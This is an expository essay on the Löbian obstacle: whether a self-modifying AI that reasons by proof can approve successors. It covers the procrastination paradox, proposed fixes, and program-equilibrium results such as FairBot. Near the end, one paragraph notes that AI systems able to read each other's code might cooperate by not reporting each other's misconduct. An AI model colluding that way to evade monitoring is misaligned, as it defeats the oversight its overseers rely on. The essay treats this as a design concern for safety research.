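A designer might build a proof system into an AI because small risks add up. Suppose an AI rewrites itself a thousand times, and each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the code that represents its goals. The chance of at least one corruption is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves some risk of this kind each time. But if the proof system's axioms are true, every rewrite that the AI proves safe is safe, however many rewrites there are.

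*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) set out the Löbian obstacle in its original form. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined the work at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. When announcing the paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why he thought proofs were worth studying, even though he didn't expect a real AI to reason about the whole world by proof. He said that an AI's first rewrites of itself would take place inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough that we can learn what a program will do from proofs about it.

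### Trusting a successor without predicting it

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, think it likely that people will build a generally intelligent system that improves itself or builds something smarter, rather than design a superintelligent system directly. The final system's behaviour would then depend on how well the first one judged its successors.

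The valve program can't judge its replacement by working out everything the replacement will do, and neither can any other builder whose successor is smarter. A builder that could work out all its successor's actions would already know what to do in every situation, so the successor would have no advantage. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. An agent that respects the principle has to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions.

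People sometimes have good reason to trust reasoning they can't predict. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and as the Alignment Forum's article *Vingean reflection* points out, this gave them good grounds to believe that it would try to win. A chess player who decides to think for another minute similarly relies on her own future thoughts without knowing what they will be, since she wouldn't need the minute if she did.

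Proving that a successor is trustworthy becomes harder as it gets more freedom. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an AI general that has to run an entire war. Programmers could use existing techniques to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Nobody could list the general's orders in advance, so any assurance about them would have to come from understanding how it reasons.

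The difficulty doesn't depend on any particular view of what the successor ought to do. Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said in an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) that a large part of the problem is building an agent that reliably does something, whatever that something is, by a method that keeps working as the agent becomes more capable.

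### The suggester and the verifier

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies the problem in a model where an agent makes one observation and takes one action. For the valve program, the observation o might be a pressure reading, and the action a might be to open the valve. A function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility of each action after each observation, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome will be on average, judged by the agent's goals. To prove statements about this function, the agent only needs a definition of it in the language of set theory. It doesn't have to be able to calculate the function's values.

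Many formal models of AI place the agent outside its environment, where nothing that happens can change how it works. In the model used here, an action includes which program the agent will run next. Installing a new version and carrying on unchanged are both possible actions, and the agent has to judge them by their consequences.

The agent has a fallback policy F, which gives a default action F(o) for every observation. The default could be to do nothing. It also has a suggester, a component that looks for something better and that may be very clever, but that the designers don't fully trust. The suggester returns either an error or an action a together with a proof, in some theory T such as ZFC, of the inequality

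EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, F(o)).

Fallenstein and Soares call this inequality the target theorem. A verifier then checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise the agent takes the default action F(o). The design resembles the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that rewrites itself.

Checking a proof is mechanical even if finding it took great ingenuity, so a simple verifier can supervise a far more capable suggester. The suggester is meant to make the agent, in AI researcher Ben Goertzel's words, "probably beneficial", and the fallback is meant to make it "almost certainly not destructive".

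We can argue that the agent will do at least as well as its fallback policy. If the suggester fails, the agent takes the default action and does exactly as well. If the suggester succeeds, T proves that the chosen action is at least as good as the default. Since we believe that whatever T proves is true, we believe that the chosen action is at least as good.

This guarantee depends on the definition of EU. If the designers leave out something important, the suggester may find a valid proof in favour of a terrible action. Fallenstein and Soares set this problem aside and ask whether the design can survive a rewrite even if the definition is right.

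### How the agent would approve a successor

The argument we just gave applies to any agent with this design, so the agent should be able to use it too. Suppose the valve program's suggester proposes installing the faster version. Once installed, the new version will observe some o′ and take an action N(o′). It has its own fallback policy F′ and its own suggester, which must also supply proofs in T. EU′ gives the expected utility of each action the new version might take.

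To approve the installation, the current program needs a proof in T that installing is at least as good as its default action. T would have to prove each of these lines:

1. EU(o, install) = B + Σ p(o′) · EU′(o′, N(o′)). The sum runs over everything the new version might observe, and p(o′) is the probability that it observes o′. B covers the cases where something, such as a power failure, stops the new version from observing and acting as designed.
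2. B + Σ p(o′) · EU′(o′, F′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, F(o)). If the new version were always to take its own default action, installing it would still be at least as good as the current default.
3. For every o′, either N(o′) = F′(o′) or □[EU′(o′, N(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, F′(o′))]. The new version takes its default action unless it has a proof that another action is at least as good.
4. For every o′ and a′, □[EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, F′(o′))] → EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, F′(o′)). If an action is provably at least as good as the default, then it is at least as good.
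5. For every o′, EU′(o′, N(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, F′(o′)), from lines 3 and 4.
6. EU(o, install) ≥ EU(o, F(o)), from lines 1, 2 and 5.

Line 6 is the theorem the program needs to prove in order to install the new version. Fallenstein and Soares assume lines 1 and 2, which are about the environment. The program can establish line 3 by inspecting the new version's source code. Line 4 comes from the soundness schema, and the rest follows by simple arithmetic.

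For example, suppose that keeping the valve shut with the current program is worth 0.6, and ignore power failures, so that B is 0. The new version will find the pressure normal with probability 0.8 and high with probability 0.2. Its default is also to keep the valve shut, which is worth 0.7 at normal pressure and 0.2 at high pressure. Following the default is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so line 2 holds. If the new version also discovers a proof that it should open the valve at high pressure, and this is worth 0.9, installing it is worth 0.74. The approval respects the Vingean principle because the current program doesn't need to foresee that discovery, only to know that the new version will never choose anything worth less than 0.7 at normal pressure or 0.2 at high pressure.

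Line 4 is necessary because the current program doesn't have the proof that the new version will find. If it did, it could check that proof and prove the inequality itself, without any general trust in T, but it would then have done the new version's reasoning in advance. To approve proofs it hasn't seen, it has to reason from "the new version will have a proof of this" to "this is true".

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reached the same step in a simpler setting. Their agent has a goal that it either achieves or doesn't, and no fallback policy to compare its actions with. It takes an action only if it has proved that the action is acceptable, meaning that it will either achieve the goal or change nothing that matters. When the agent considers building another of the same kind, it can prove that the new agent will act only on a proof that the action is acceptable. To conclude from this that the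 new agent's actions will be acceptable, it again needs the soundness schema.

Their main results concern deterministic environments, and they describe their extension to probabilities and expected utility as very crude. The model of Fallenstein and Soares includes uncertainty and degrees of success from the start. It also lets an agent approve an action that might fail, if the action is at least as good on average as the default. The obstacle remains after all these changes, so it doesn't come from the all-or-nothing goals of the original version.

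### What happens if the theory trusts itself

We could try to supply line 4 by adding the soundness schema for T to T's own axioms. The diagonal lemma lets us write down a theory that extends ZFC and contains the soundness schema for itself, but by Löb's theorem such a theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every target theorem, so the verifier would be useless.

Löb's theorem still applies if a more cautious designer adds only line 4, which concerns a single inequality, and leaves out the rest of the schema. Let P be the statement that EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, F′(o′)) for every observation o′ and action a′.

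1. If T proves P, then T proves the inequality for each particular observation and action.
2. By line 4 of the approval argument, the inequality is then true in each case, so P is true.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.

P means that no action is worse than the new version's default action. As Fallenstein and Soares remark, this would make the new fallback policy the worst possible policy. For the valve program, T would prove that opening the valve is at least as good as keeping it shut, whatever the pressure. Each version would have a valid proof for any action its suggester proposed, including the most dangerous. If T could also prove that an action is worse than the default in even one case, it would prove a contradiction.

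The verifier works perfectly throughout. It accepts only valid proofs, but the added axiom has made proofs of false statements available.

### The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in a 2013 report, leads to a similar failure. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an agent wants a single button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

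There is only one possible observation, so we can leave it out of the notation. Pressing has utility 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next action is worth. If w is the action that the same program will choose at the next step, then

EU(press) = 1 and EU(wait) = EU(w).

The fallback policy is to press. To be allowed to wait, the agent needs a proof that EU(wait) ≥ EU(press). If its theory contains the soundness schema for itself, it can reason as follows:

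1. At the next step, I will either press the button or have a proof that my action is at least as good as pressing.
2. If I press, then EU(w) = 1.
3. If I have a proof that EU(w) ≥ EU(press), then by the soundness schema this is true, so EU(w) ≥ 1.
4. Either way, EU(wait) = EU(w) ≥ 1 = EU(press).

This is a valid proof of the target theorem for waiting. If the suggester submits it, the verifier accepts it and the agent waits. At every later step the agent is in the same situation with the same program, so the suggester submits the same proof and the agent waits again, never pressing the button.

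Each time the agent waits, it assumes that a later decision will be sound. That decision relies on the same assumption about the one after it, so the agent never presses the button. The mistake doesn't show up in the equation EU(wait) = EU(w), because if the agent's next action is also to wait, the equation reduces to EU(wait) = EU(wait), which is true for any value of EU(wait).

This reasoning would be harmless if the chain of decisions had an end. Suppose the button stops working after the tenth step. At the tenth step the agent can see that waiting is worth nothing, so it has to press the button, and waiting at any of the first nine steps does no damage. Without a deadline, no step forces the agent to press the button.

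Making the agent impatient would also block this particular argument. If every step of delay reduced the value of pressing by a tenth, waiting could be worth at most 0.9, and the proof above would fail at line 4. But the theory would still contain the soundness schema for itself, so it would still be inconsistent, and a sufficiently thorough suggester would find some other proof in favour of waiting. Impatience would also change the goal. We might want an AI to complete a task that can safely be done at any time, as long as it gets done.

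The informal argument applies to any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough. A person who keeps planning to start a piece of work tomorrow might make the same mistake without proving anything. Fallenstein and Soares note that other versions of the argument have created problems for two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, one of which used probabilities instead of proofs.

### What happens if the theory is ZFC

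We could instead leave out the soundness schema and have both versions of the valve program use ordinary ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent. ZFC doesn't prove the absurd statement that the fallback policy is the worst possible. By Löb's theorem, it doesn't prove line 4 either, so the approval argument fails. The program can still prove that the new version will act only on valid proofs, but not that those actions will be good. So it rejects the faster version and takes its default action.

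In the Löbian obstacle, a program refuses to install a faster version of itself only because it has no proof that doing so is harmless. There is no known ZFC proof of a flaw in the faster version, and anyone who trusts ZFC can see that installing it is harmless.

The same thing happens if the new version is an exact copy of the old one. Suppose the program's default is to close the valve and shut itself down. The program then needs a proof to stay on for another step, and its successor is itself. It would have to show that its own next decision will be at least as good as a safe default, and it can't do this by the general argument even though the program won't change.

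The obstacle still leaves room for some rewrites. Suppose the successor is a simple controller that opens the valve whenever the pressure exceeds a fixed limit. The controller won't produce any proofs that the program would have to trust, so the program may be able to prove directly that the rule is safe. It could also approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory whose soundness it can prove. But it can't approve, on general grounds, a successor that will make new discoveries in the same theory. This seriously restricts a system that is meant to improve itself, because a more capable successor is useful mainly for the discoveries it will make.

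Fallenstein and Soares point out that the restriction has a benefit. An agent that uses ZFC can't complete the argument for waiting in the button example, because line 3 relies on the soundness schema. Without a proof in favour of waiting, the agent takes its default action and presses the button.

No cleverer proof will lead the agent to wait. Let waiting be worth 1 if the agent eventually presses the button and 0 if it never does, and suppose the suggester is deterministic and returns the same suggestion whenever it faces the same situation. If the suggester found a proof in ZFC that waiting is at least as good as pressing, the agent would wait, face the same situation again, and keep waiting forever. We can formalize this calculation in ZFC, so ZFC would also prove that the agent never presses the button and that waiting is worth 0. But pressing is worth 1, so ZFC would be inconsistent.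 If ZFC is consistent, the suggester never finds such a proof and the agent presses the button at the first opportunity.

This means that waiting for one step would have been harmless, since the same program would have pressed the button at the next step. But the suggester can't give the agent a proof of this, because the agent would then wait at every step, making it false. In this example the agent does better because it can't prove something true about its own future behaviour.

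Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. This is difficult because the argument for waiting is a special case of the argument for installing the faster valve program. Waiting hands the decision to a successor with the same design, whose default action is to press. Lines 1 and 2 of the approval argument hold, and the remaining steps follow from the soundness schema. An agent can't separate the two cases by checking that its successor follows the right rule, because the successor does so in both. It would need some further reason to think its successors will eventually do the task instead of passing it on.

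## Can an agent that reasons by proof regain trust in its successors?

A theory cannot prove its own soundness schema, but a slightly stronger theory can. The simplest way around the Löbian obstacle is therefore to give each successor slightly weaker axioms than its builder's.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of theories for this purpose that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had discussed earlier. The first theory, T₀, is ZFC. Each later theory adds the soundness schema for the one before it, so T₁ proves that T₀ is reliable, T₂ proves that T₁ is reliable, and so on. All of them are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the sets built below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC is consistent.

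If the valve program reasons in T₇ and its replacement in T₆, the approval argument works, because T₇ includes the soundness schema for T₆. The replacement can then approve a version that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the program reasons in ZFC and can't approve another version this way. Starting at level one million would only postpone the problem, and not for long, because in this model continuing unchanged also counts as handing over to a successor. Each version also has weaker axioms than the last, which is strange for a system meant to improve itself.

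### Statements that a calculation could refute

Fallenstein showed in 2013 that the levels can go up instead of down. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories U₀, U₁, U₂, … in which each theory proves "if the next theory proves P, then P". This holds for every P of the form "every number t has property F", where a calculation can settle whether any particular t has F.

If the environment is computable, running it for t steps settles whether the AI destroys the world by time t. So "for every t, there is no disaster up to time t" has the right form. Suppose U₁ proved this statement and it was false. A disaster would then happen at some particular step, perhaps step 5,000. U₁ could also prove that the disaster happens, by calculating the first 5,000 steps, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore never proves a false statement of this form. The valve program needed soundness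 because a consistent theory can prove false statements of other forms, but here U₀ only has to prove that U₁ is consistent.

It may seem impossible for this to continue forever. One way to arrange it is a countdown from an event that never happens. Let PA(0) be Peano arithmetic, and let each PA(j+1) be PA plus the statement that PA(j) is consistent. Let Uₙ be PA plus the axiom "if ZFC is inconsistent, and its first contradiction has code k, then PA(k−n) is consistent". Uₙ can prove that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering two cases:

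1. ZFC is consistent. Then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent too, because ZFC proves all its axioms.
2. ZFC has a first contradiction, with code k. A calculation shows that k is larger than n+1. By the axiom of Uₙ, PA(k−n) is consistent. This theory includes the statement that PA(k−n−1) is consistent, which gives it the extra axiom of Uₙ₊₁. So Uₙ₊₁ is part of a consistent theory.

Each step reduces the countdown by one. If ZFC is consistent, k doesn't exist, so the countdown never ends and the extra axioms are all true. But the calculation in case 2 has to be repeated at each stage. None of these theories can do it for every n at once, because that would prove ZFC consistent.

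The restriction on P also blocks the procrastination paradox in its original form. "The agent eventually presses the button" means that there is some time at which the agent presses it. If this is false, no finite calculation will reveal that, so a consistent theory might prove it anyway. An agent that uses this sequence therefore has no general reason to believe a successor's proof that the button will eventually be pressed.

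Most goals involve more than avoiding disaster. To cover them, Fallenstein and Soares give each time step a weight, with the weights adding up to a finite total. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the reward at each step is at most 1, then everything after the third step can add at most 1/8. "This action is at least as good as the default" is then equivalent to a statement about finite sums: for all T and T′, the action's reward over T steps, plus the most that later steps could add, is at least the default's reward over T′ steps. This has the required form if the rewards and weights can be computed. An agent can therefore approve an unlimited series of rewrites, provided it cares less and less about the distant future.

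### An unspecified number of steps

Fallenstein also devised parametric polymorphism, another way to stop the countdown from ending. The agent keeps the same theory throughout, but the theory has a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified number. The agent acts if it can prove that its action is safe for the next κ steps. An extra axiom schema lets the agent conclude that, if κ is greater than 0, anything the theory proves about κ is true of κ−1.

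The agent can use the extra axioms to approve a successor with the same theory and the same rule. The successor will act only after proving that its action is safe for κ steps. The axioms let the agent conclude from such a proof that the action is safe for at least κ−1 steps. Handing over takes one step, so the agent can prove safety for κ steps in total, as its rule requires. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the agent's conclusion is slightly weaker than the statement its successor proved.

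The discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that later agents never discover that κ has run out, because they never learn anything about its value and can always approve another agent of the same kind.

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) tried to implement a related idea, model polymorphism, in working software. HOL stands for higher-order logic, the basis of a popular family of proof assistants (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015), which are programs that help people write proofs and check every step. Kumar and his collaborators had already described HOL inside HOL and proved that whatever the inner copy proves is true in every model, meaning every interpretation that makes its axioms true.

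This doesn't yet allow the outer logic to conclude P when the inner copy proves P, because P might mean something different in the model. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that builds a model mirroring the types and definitions of the outer logic. For almost any expression, such as "the number after x", the program also produces a proof that the expression means the same in the model as in the outer logic. So if the inner copy proves P, then P is true in this model, and therefore true.

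To build the mirror, Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume that the outer logic has a type large enough to hold a copy of the rest, which amounts to assuming a large cardinal. The inner copy can't use that assumption again, so the principle supports only one step of trust. To allow repeated steps, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and extended the software to support model polymorphism.

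Kumar's team then tried to apply this in Botworld, a simple simulated world, and to prove a theorem in HOL about an agent that modifies itself several times. This turned out to be a massive undertaking. In Creighton's 2019 interview, Kumar said they had built much of the infrastructure and better understood what the theorem and a prototype agent would require, but he didn't report finishing either.

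### Acting on what is assertible

The valve program could also use an assistant that only searches for proofs. Suppose the assistant reports a proof in S, the program's own theory, that opening the valve is safe. The program then knows that S proves this, but it can't conclude from this that opening the valve is safe. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

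Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, avoids this by adding a predicate to the theory. Assert(P) means that P has a perfect rational justification, whether or not the justification is a formal proof in some fixed theory. Three of the principles for it are:

- Capture: P → Assert(P).
- Distribution: Assert(P → Q) → (Assert(P) → Assert(Q)).
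- Generalization: if each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is assertible, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.

Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, Assert(P) → P, because accepting it would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including those that rely on it. The logic is also intuitionistic, so the theory doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

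A sentence L that is equivalent to ¬Assert(L) shows why these omissions matter. If L holds, then L isn't assertible, but by capture it is, so the theory proves ¬L. If the theory also had Assert(L) → L, it could infer from ¬L that L isn't assertible. That is equivalent to L, so the theory would be inconsistent. Without that principle, the argument proves only ¬L and yields no contradiction.

A final axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. By capture, this axiom is assertible too. Each proof step preserves assertibility, so the theory can prove that everything it proves is assertible. It can even prove that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the conclusion is Assert(P) rather than P.

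Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that Assert(P) also permits any action that P would permit. The assistant's report is now sufficient, because the program can prove that anything the assistant has proved is assertible.

The program still can't conclude that the valve is safe. It opens the valve because its designers decided that it is enough for the valve's safety to be assertible. They rely on a theorem that Weaver proved outside the extended theory. It says that if S is sound, the extended theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that such a statement is assertible. Consistency would not be enough, because if S is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. So the designers still need to trust that S is sound, but the program no longer has to check its assistant's proofs.

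A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve, because the program has to endorse all the successor's future decisions in advance. Weaver cautiously suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

For successors that do act, Weaver uses another endless countdown. The first agent acts when it can prove that its goal is assertible κ₁ times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". The second agent needs only κ₂ layers, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and so on. Since the first agent knows that the second agent's theorems are assertible, it can add the missing layer and approve the second agent. No sequence of ordinary whole numbers can decrease forever, but ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite number of these equations, so adding them all to a consistent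 theory doesn't make it inconsistent. Weaver admits that the result is nonstandard and suspects that any solution to the problem in its present form would be too.

### Payor's chocolate program

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post by cousin_it, simplifies the question further with a problem about chocolate. We ask a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose source code it can read, as its successor. We want it to take the chocolate and to accept a broad range of successors, but every program in every chain of successors must take the chocolate too.

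A program that refuses all successors is safe but useless. One that accepts only exact copies of itself would reject a copy with an extra comment in the code. A third program, X, accepts Y if PA proves the statement P, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", where a winner is a program whose chains of successors all take the chocolate. But X accepts every program. If P is provable, then X accepts Y, so if X is a winner, Y must be one too, which is P. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, and X accepts Y even if Y refuses the chocolate.

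James Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, starts from the natural rule. Call a program good if it takes the chocolate and every program in every finite chain of successors starting from it does too. Bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y if its theory T proves that Y is good. To accept itself, Bot would need a proof that Bot is good. It can't have one if T is consistent:

1. Bot is good exactly when all the programs it accepts are good. So "Bot is good" is equivalent to "for every Y, if □(Y is good), then Y is good".
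2. Let N be a program that refuses chocolate. If T proved that Bot is good, it would prove □(N is good) → N is good.
3. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that N is good.
4. But T proves that N is not good, since N refuses chocolate. So T would be inconsistent.

Payor changes what the program has to prove. A program is good* if it takes the chocolate and, for every Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is good*. This definition refers to itself only inside the provability predicate, so the diagonal lemma provides a formula that satisfies it. Bot* takes the chocolate, and it accepts Y if T proves that Y is good*.

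1. Bot* takes the chocolate, so it is good* if, for every Y that it accepts, □(Y is good*).
2. Bot* accepts Y exactly when □(Y is good*).
3. So "Bot* is good*" is equivalent to "for every Y, if □(Y is good*), then □(Y is good*)", which is trivially true.

T proves this, so Bot* accepts itself. It also accepts every successor that Bot would accept, and it accepts Bot.

Bot* only has to prove that each new successor will come with a proof, whereas Bot had to prove in advance that all the proofs its successors would ever rely on were correct. If T is sound, this weaker requirement is enough to ensure that every program in the chain takes the chocolate. The first program takes it and has a provably good* successor. Since T is sound, that successor really is good*, so it takes the chocolate too, and the same argument applies to each later successor. But Bot* cannot make this argument itself, and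 it never concludes that its successors' proofs are correct.

Payor points out that Bot* rejects a program that accepts successors after proving only that a proof of their goodness exists, even though such a program is safe if T is sound. To accept it, Bot* would have to infer "Y is provably good*" from "it is provable that Y is provably good*", which is the kind of trust it still lacks. The method also works only because the definition has an extra box exactly where the successor will search for a proof, so Payor considers it brittle and specific to this problem. Payor also notes that someone had suggested the idea thirteen years earlier. One reader worried that different solutions to the self-referring definition would produce programs that rejected each other, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

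Another limit is that Payor's method seems suitable for rules that every successor must obey, but not for tasks that successors can pass on. The chocolate problem sets a rule, because every program in the chain must take the chocolate immediately. Suppose instead that one of them has to take it eventually, and call a program fine if it either takes the chocolate or hands over to a successor that is provably fine. Let D be a program that always hands over to a copy of itself. Then D is fine exactly when T proves that D is fine. This makes "D is fine" Henkin's sentence, so T proves it. D therefore counts as fine even though no program ever takes the chocolate, which is the procrastination paradox again.

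### One proof for each case

The logician Sergei Artemov has drawn a similar distinction in work on consistency since 2019. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it can't prove the single sentence "no proof in PA ends in a contradiction". Artemov argues that we should understand consistency as a series of claims, one for each proof in PA, that the proof doesn't end in a contradiction. PA proves every claim in the series, and it also proves that a single procedure finds a proof of each claim.

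Weaver gives a short argument that this may guarantee little. For any number g, S can prove that the statement "g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1" is provable in S. Either g isn't such a code, and a calculation confirms this, or it is, and then S is inconsistent and proves everything. The argument would also work if S were inconsistent. Artemov's procedure is more informative because it relies on definitions of truth for statements of limited complexity, which are available in PA.

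ZFC can do something similar with sets of axioms. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes, ZFC proves that any finite set of its axioms has a consistency proof in ZFC. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC would be consistent if all these provable consistency statements were true. Inferring that they are true because they are provable again requires soundness. Bot* doesn't have to make that inference, because its standard for successors requires only proofs, but someone who wants to be sure about the chocolate does.

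### Keeping the trust outside the theory

All these constructions may seem unnecessary. Anyone who acts on proofs in a logic L must already believe that L is sound. This belief is about how the symbols of L relate to the world, and it doesn't have to be a theorem of L. An agent could hold this belief and apply it to every proof in L, no matter who found the proof. On this view, Löb's theorem shows only that L can't prove its own connection to the world, and we had no reason to expect that it could.

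This is a reasonable account of delegating proofs. If a faster computer sends the agent a valid proof in L, the agent can treat it as its own. But the account fails when the successor also acts on the belief that L is sound and uses it to approve successors of its own. Its decisions then depend on a stronger theory, L′, which combines L with that belief. To approve an agent that reasons in L′, the first agent needs to believe that L′ is sound, which is the same problem one level up. The belief can't also assert its own soundness, because a theory of this strength that contains the axiom schema "L plus this very schema is sound" is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

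A defender could answer that the successor's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces only valid proofs in L, but that would make the successor just a proof-searching assistant like Weaver's. To install an independent successor, an agent needs a rule that permits it to do so, and a belief that doesn't change any of the agent's decisions doesn't provide that rule.

### Limits on the length of proofs

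Real programs can search only through proofs of limited length, so we might hope to avoid Löb's theorem by trusting only short proofs. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k symbols. For any particular k and P, a theory like PA proves □ₖP → P. If P has a proof of that length, PA proves P. If it doesn't, PA can prove that no such proof exists, by a case-by-case check of every text of at most k symbols. But this check is too long to be practical for any realistic k, so an agent would want a short general argument instead.

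Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to such general arguments. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Suppose T proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For this to hold, f(k) has to grow faster than the number of digits in k, with some allowance for the extra length of proofs about proofs. The argument is the same as for the ordinary theorem, with a count of the symbols used in each step.

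The theorem also has a welcome consequence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

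When FairBot meets its own copy, each program's choice seems to depend on the other choosing first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none answered correctly at first without a hint. Most expected both searches to fail. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy.

1. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. FairBot's search will find it, so FairBot will cooperate, and p(k) is true.
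2. This reasoning works for every k, and T can carry it out. So T proves that, for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k).
3. By the bounded theorem, T proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.
4. This is a single proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as k has digits, so for large k the result fits within the limit of k symbols.
5. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

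FairBot is like the patient at the mineral baths, whose cure works if she believes it will. FairBot is built so that a proof that it cooperates makes it cooperate, which makes the statement □ₖp(k) → p(k) true. The valve program's design gives no such guarantee, because proving that a valve is safe doesn't make it safe. This is why two copies of a program can rely on each other to cooperate, while the same program may be unable to approve a copy of itself as its successor.

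FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that its proof system is sound. It can also cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies of it, whereas earlier cooperative programs compared source code and would defect against a copy with one extra comment. Critch proved that any two programs, even with different code and different proof-search limits, cooperate if each cooperates whenever it can prove the other will, and if their limits are large enough and allow extra room for an opponent with long code.

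### Programs that read each other's code

Critch had assumed that a proof of length k can be checked inside the system by a proof whose length is proportional to k. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) instead proved a weaker bound for a concrete system based on PA. Their bound is a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the theorem. Computer-checked proofs in the language Lean support their results. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines.

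They also settled what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and, in their system, turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. If both programs cooperated, the swap would show that both defect, and vice versa, which is impossible. The two programs must therefore do opposite things. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates.

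Another program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". In a 2022 paper, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell stated that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues later proved that it defects against every opponent if the limit on proof length is large enough. Suppose there is a short proof that the program defects. That proof also shows that it doesn't cooperate, so "if I cooperate, you will defect" is provable, and the program defects. Since a short proof that it defects would make it defect, the bounded theorem implies that it does.

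Some outcomes are still unknown because they depend on proving that a search for a proof will fail. Suppose FairBot meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is FairBot's mirror image. That proof doesn't exist, so the program cooperates. To know this, FairBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that the other program's search, also limited to k symbols, will find nothing. If such a proof exists, the proof system can also prove, in about k symbols, that it has no contradiction of about k symbols or fewer. Nobody knows whether it can, so the difficulty of proving one's own consistency remains in a bounded form.

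Duclaux and colleagues also studied what happens when programs have less information about each other. Each program gets a probability distribution over eight possible opponents, and cooperates if the total probability of those it would cooperate with is high enough. Transparency ranges from 0, where the program has no information about its opponent, to 1, where it is told exactly which program it faces. When programs required a probability of at least 0.8, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at a transparency of 0.48 but not at 0.47. At 0.48, every simulated population of programs, in which the more successful types spread, ended up fully cooperative. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

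The sharp threshold depends partly on a convention for the open cases. With the opposite convention, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. The eight programs are also far simpler than a neural network, whose code is ill-suited to short proofs about what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in these games because cooperation isn't always desirable. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misconduct, mutual cooperation means that neither reports the other, so designers may want to limit what the two can learn about each other.

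## Does reasoning with probabilities allow an agent to trust itself?

An agent that acts only on proofs has no basis for acting until it finds one. People rarely reason this way. A mathematician may be 95% confident in an unproved conjecture, and may also expect her opinion to be more accurate after another year's work. Researchers have therefore asked whether an agent that reasons with probabilities could avoid the obstacle of Löb's theorem and trust its later conclusions.

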